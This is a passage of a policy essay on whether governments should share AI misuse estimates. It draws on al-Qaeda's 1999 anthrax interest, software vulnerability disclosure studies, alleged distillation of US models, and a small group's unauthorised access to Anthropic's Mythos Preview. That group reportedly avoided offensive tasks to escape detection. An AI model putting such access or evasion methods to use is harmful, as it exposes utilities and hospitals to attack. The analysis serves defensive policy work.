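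Trump argued against openness after the September summit, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

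If Trump is right about the size of the lead, the race games make his position look odd. A country that is far ahead has the most to gain from proving it, since its rival may then stop cutting corners to win. Trump has already announced the lead, so secrecy only leaves China without a reason to believe him. Khrushchev's boasts are a poor precedent for claiming a lead without proof.

The case for secrecy is stronger if the gap is small. On cyber tasks, China's GLM-5.3 was only months behind the best released American models, and proving that the gap is that small might encourage both countries to hurry. Secrecy also makes sense, whatever the size of the gap, if proving a capability would teach the rival how to catch up. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and China may too, so neither government can be sure how close the race is.

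The two governments could start with forecasts that reveal nothing about either side's unreleased models. American and Chinese testers can run the same tests on GLM-5.3 and check each other's results. They could then exchange estimates, with supporting evidence, of when the next open-weight models will be able to carry out a complete cyber attack. Both countries have hospitals and water utilities that criminals could attack with such a model. Neither government would have to disclose how far ahead or behind it was to take part in the exchange.

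## Do published estimates attract attackers?

Any estimate that American and Chinese officials exchanged could also reach criminals. People who favor withholding estimates assume that some criminals who saw one would attempt an attack they would not otherwise have tried. An attack that follows a warning doesn't prove that the warning prompted it, because the attacker may have been planning it already, or officials may have issued the warning because attacks had begun.

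### What al-Qaeda wrote about its enemy's warnings

On the night before Kabul fell to the Northern Alliance in November 2001, someone stole two computers from al-Qaeda's central office there. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought them for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarised Cullison's account, one of them, a desktop, held nearly a thousand text documents, and its main user had been Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy.

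One document was a message that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, who ran al-Qaeda's military committee. Cullison quoted it in *The Atlantic* in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reprints the passage. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make.

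This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri privately told a colleague that the warnings had prompted al-Qaeda's interest. But he was also arguing for a new programme, and the enemy's fear helped his case. Al-Qaeda's interest may also have begun earlier than his message implies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| early 1990s | al-Qaeda's formal structure includes a committee for weapons of mass destruction |
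| 1995 | the cult Aum Shinrikyo releases nerve gas on the Tokyo subway |
| November 1997 | US Defense Secretary William Cohen holds up a bag of sugar on television and says that as much anthrax could kill half of Washington |
| 1998 | bin Laden calls acquiring such weapons a religious duty |
| April 1999 | al-Zawahiri writes to Atif |
| May 1999 | the programme begins |

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Tokyo attack. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda was following another group's example before it noticed the American warnings. The Combating Terrorism Center thinks al-Zawahiri may have had Cohen's broadcast in mind, and mentions an allegation that a photograph of Cohen with the sugar was found in Afghanistan. The older committee doesn't settle the matter, because it may have dealt with other weapons.

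The warnings probably helped turn a general interest in such weapons into a biological programme. Lewis and colleagues make the stronger claim that American concern prompted the programme. They also say that Japan developed biological weapons because the Western powers' renunciation of them in the Geneva Protocol suggested that the weapons were useful.

Al-Qaeda's programme achieved very little on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest approach, and a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, went to Europe to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax. Rauf failed to get one, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, continued the work in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in late 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. An American commission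 concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies first estimated, but the Combating Terrorism Center describes no usable weapon.

The warnings may even have misled al-Qaeda about how hard the work would be. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and still ended up spraying a harmless vaccine strain over part of Tokyo. A misuse estimate for an AI model could be more dangerous than a warning like Cohen's, because it would point to a possible substitute for the specialist al-Qaeda couldn't find. In 2025, AI would have been a poor substitute, judging by the trial in which it gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory.

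Outsiders know what al-Zawahiri thought only because a reporter obtained stolen computers. Other groups may have reacted to the same warnings without leaving a record, and many more must have heard them and done nothing.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

Software security has better data. Companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of warnings about software flaws each year, usually with a *patch*, an update that fixes the flaw. Other researchers count the attacks that exploit these flaws.

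*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) reports the largest increase. Using data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software, the study identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by up to 100,000 times.

The first attackers were already at work before disclosure, so disclosure can't have given them the idea, but it probably gave it to many others. Some of the increase may also have come from the original attackers, who had less reason to save a flaw for a few valuable targets once it was no longer secret. Bilge and Dumitras couldn't separate these effects because they had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed undisclosed.

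Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, compared attacks on published flaws with attacks on flaws that were still secret. They recorded attacks on 14 *honeypots*, decoy computers with no legitimate users, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They then matched the attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws, of which attackers used only 44. For each period, they subtracted the change in attacks on secret flaws from the change in attacks on published ones. If attacks on published flaws rose by three a day and attacks on secret ones rose by two, for example, they would attribute one attack a day to publication.

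Using this method, they reported that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. That figure seems to include an arithmetic error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the paper's averages gives an effect of about 0.27, which becomes slightly negative without the first week, when attackers hit the secret flaws unusually often.

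Arora and colleagues also ran a regression they considered more reliable, which compares each flaw with itself over time. From this, they estimated that publication added about 0.11 attacks per computer per day. Their results are consistent with a small increase in attacks but are weak evidence for a large one.

Researchers found clearer signs that attackers learn from details. When a company published a flaw with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when it published the flaw alone. A patch shows an attacker what the programmers changed, and therefore where the flaw was. A misuse estimate that names the route from a utility's office network to its pumps would likewise save attackers some searching.

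Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used far more decoys in a later study, *The CVE Wayback Machine*. They rented about 300 cloud servers at a time and replaced each after ten minutes, which let them watch 5 million internet addresses over two years. They saw attacks on 63 newly published flaws. In 90% of cases, the flaw was public before the first attack they observed, and attacks were concentrated in the days and weeks after publication.

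Publication also helped defenders. About 95% of the individual attacks came after a security company had released a rule that could detect and block them, although not every network would have installed the rule at once. Pauley and colleagues did not track flaws that stayed secret, so their data can't show how many attacks would have happened without publication.

### When the attacks come first

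Sometimes attackers prompt the warning. GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* reports on 103 days of traffic aimed at network hardware from 18 makers. The company detected 104 surges in activity, and 68 of them came before the disclosure of a flaw in the same maker's products, by a median of 11 days. For one Cisco flaw that featured in a Five Eyes warning, GreyNoise saw eight surges before Cisco published anything, the first 39 days ahead.

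GreyNoise sells this kind of monitoring, so it benefits if surges look like a good predictor. But a published warning can't have caused a surge that came before it, though a leaked draft could have. Anyone who counted only the attacks after the Cisco disclosure would have blamed the warning for interest that attackers already had.

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) studied something closer to a government estimate, the public list that the US cyber defence agency, CISA, keeps of flaws attackers are already using. It found that on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, interest in a flaw grew no faster after CISA listed it than before.

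This is mildly reassuring, because an official warning apparently drew little extra attention. But the study measured attention, not attacks, and criminals may not show their interest on GitHub. CISA lists only flaws that some attackers already know about, whereas a forecast about N4 could tell attackers something new.

### Twice as many flaws

By mid-November 2026, the year's total of warnings about security flaws had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The increase was mostly due to people using AI to find flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

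If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total. The 2025 total was below 50,000, and 1.4% of 50,000 is 700. The same share of 100,000 is 1,400, so a company's security staff might have about twice as many urgent repairs to make. If attackers had been able to exploit only 700 flaws a year, the share would have fallen to 0.7%.

The increase may be even larger. CyberScoop reported an early count for 2025 of 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. But attacks on a year's flaws can be discovered after the year ends, so counts made at different times aren't strictly comparable.

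None of this shows that the extra warnings caused the extra attacks. Attackers have AI too and could have found some of the flaws themselves. Flaws that people found with AI also seem no more attractive to attackers than others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.3%, which was about the rate for all flaws.

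Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, allows a closer test. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 large American participants with firms that lacked access. The participants' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

To study attacks, Mosk also compared the Glasswing participants with 26 large firms from outside China, because attacks on Chinese products take much longer to come to light. Relative to those firms, the number of participants' flaws that attackers exploited did not detectably change. The participants disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Their total disclosures rose by at least two thirds, so the share that attackers exploited fell.

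The number of Glasswing flaws with published exploit code (a working demonstration of how to use the flaw) also rose by about two thirds. Mosk's explanation for the lack of a surge in attacks is that AI found flaws that attackers had not yet discovered, and the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is some of the best evidence that publishing many more detailed warnings need not lead to many more attacks. But the counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

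Mosk's exploitation data come from catalogues of attacks, whose dates can be unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 exploited flaws from several such catalogues and other public sources. For about two thirds of the flaws, the earliest recorded date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which could be long after the first attack. One of their data collectors had also recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and this mistake produced 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Such a mistake makes publication appear to cause attacks immediately.

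Mosk also found that people search for software flaws where they expect to succeed. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws to software companies, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. Still, if honest researchers switch targets when AI changes their chances of success, criminals who read that N4 works against water utilities might do the same.

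Attackers would probably respond less to a misuse estimate than to a disclosed flaw. Anyone with the right skills can use a disclosed flaw at once, whereas a gang that reads about N4 still has to get into the model. But a disclosed flaw usually comes with a patch, and utilities that need seven months to replace their equipment have no comparable fix. Fewer attackers might respond to the estimate, but they could do more damage.

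### Who got into Mythos Preview, and why

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to it on the day of the announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

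Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group had used the model regularly since then, but not for cyber attacks. The group seems to have acted out of curiosity, but it reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cyber security centre, Cal-CSIC, says that three people were involved and that by 28 April the company had revoked the access and reported no other problems of this kind.

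The timing suggests that the announcement may have attracted the group. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's message was "effectively a challenge", like a hacking contest in which getting into Mythos counts as winning. Mosk records that Anthropic's partners had also been using the model since March, so it had been in use outside the company for weeks before the group got in.

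But the group was apparently interested in unreleased models generally. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group had access to others from Anthropic. The group could also have known about Mythos beforehand, because *Fortune* had reported the model's existence after a security lapse exposed details. Nobody has said publicly when the vendor received the model, so the group may simply have got in on the first day it could.

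David Lindner of Contrast Security emphasized opportunity over motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. An attempt took the group almost no effort.

The announcement may well have influenced which model the group tried and when, but it probably didn't give them the idea of looking for unreleased models. There is no sign that a government estimate played a part, and AISI's evaluation can't have prompted the first access because it came out six days later.

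### Copying without a tip

Large companies and states may not need an estimate to know which models are valuable. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The firms included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

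The alleged method is *distillation*, which means collecting one model's answers to train another. It doesn't require a copy of the first model's weights. Any company that builds its own models can tell which rival models are worth copying from public test results or by using the products. If the accusation is true, the firms acted like the well-informed state in the earlier comparison of attackers, which would attempt an attack with or without a leaked estimate.

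The accusation was also a public warning, from which other developers could learn that three American agencies considered distillation effective enough to be a serious problem. Most serious competitors presumably knew that already, but a smaller company might not have.

### What a leak would look like

The reporting on Mythos and the accusation about copying don't point to a leaked government forecast. If a leaked forecast had prompted another attempt, outsiders might never find out, because a thief has no reason to explain what prompted the theft and a government may not know that a document has leaked. Governments also seem to have exchanged few detailed forecasts about named models, so there may have been little to leak. A lack of known cases would therefore be only weak evidence that leaks are harmless.

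Developers and AI institutes could collect better evidence by comparing models with and without published estimates. Suppose Norrland detects an average of 40 suspicious attempts per week to get into N4 before an institute publishes an estimate about it, and 70 per week afterward. Over the same period, weekly attempts on a similar model with no published estimate rise from 40 to 60. The estimate might then account for ten of the 30 extra attempts on N4. The institute could choose the publication week at random, so that publication would not routinely coincide with a launch or a burst of news.

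This would work only for attempts that Norrland notices. Its records would include many attempts by clumsy amateurs and few by careful intelligence services, and a small rise in the number of attempts could hide a large rise in the attackers' skill.

Governments could use honeypots in confidential documents. Britain might put the address of a decoy login page in the full N4 estimate, with a different address in each ally's copy, and tell the allies not to visit it. If someone visited one of the pages, Britain would learn that the estimate had probably leaked, whose copy it was, and that the reader was interested enough to try the address.
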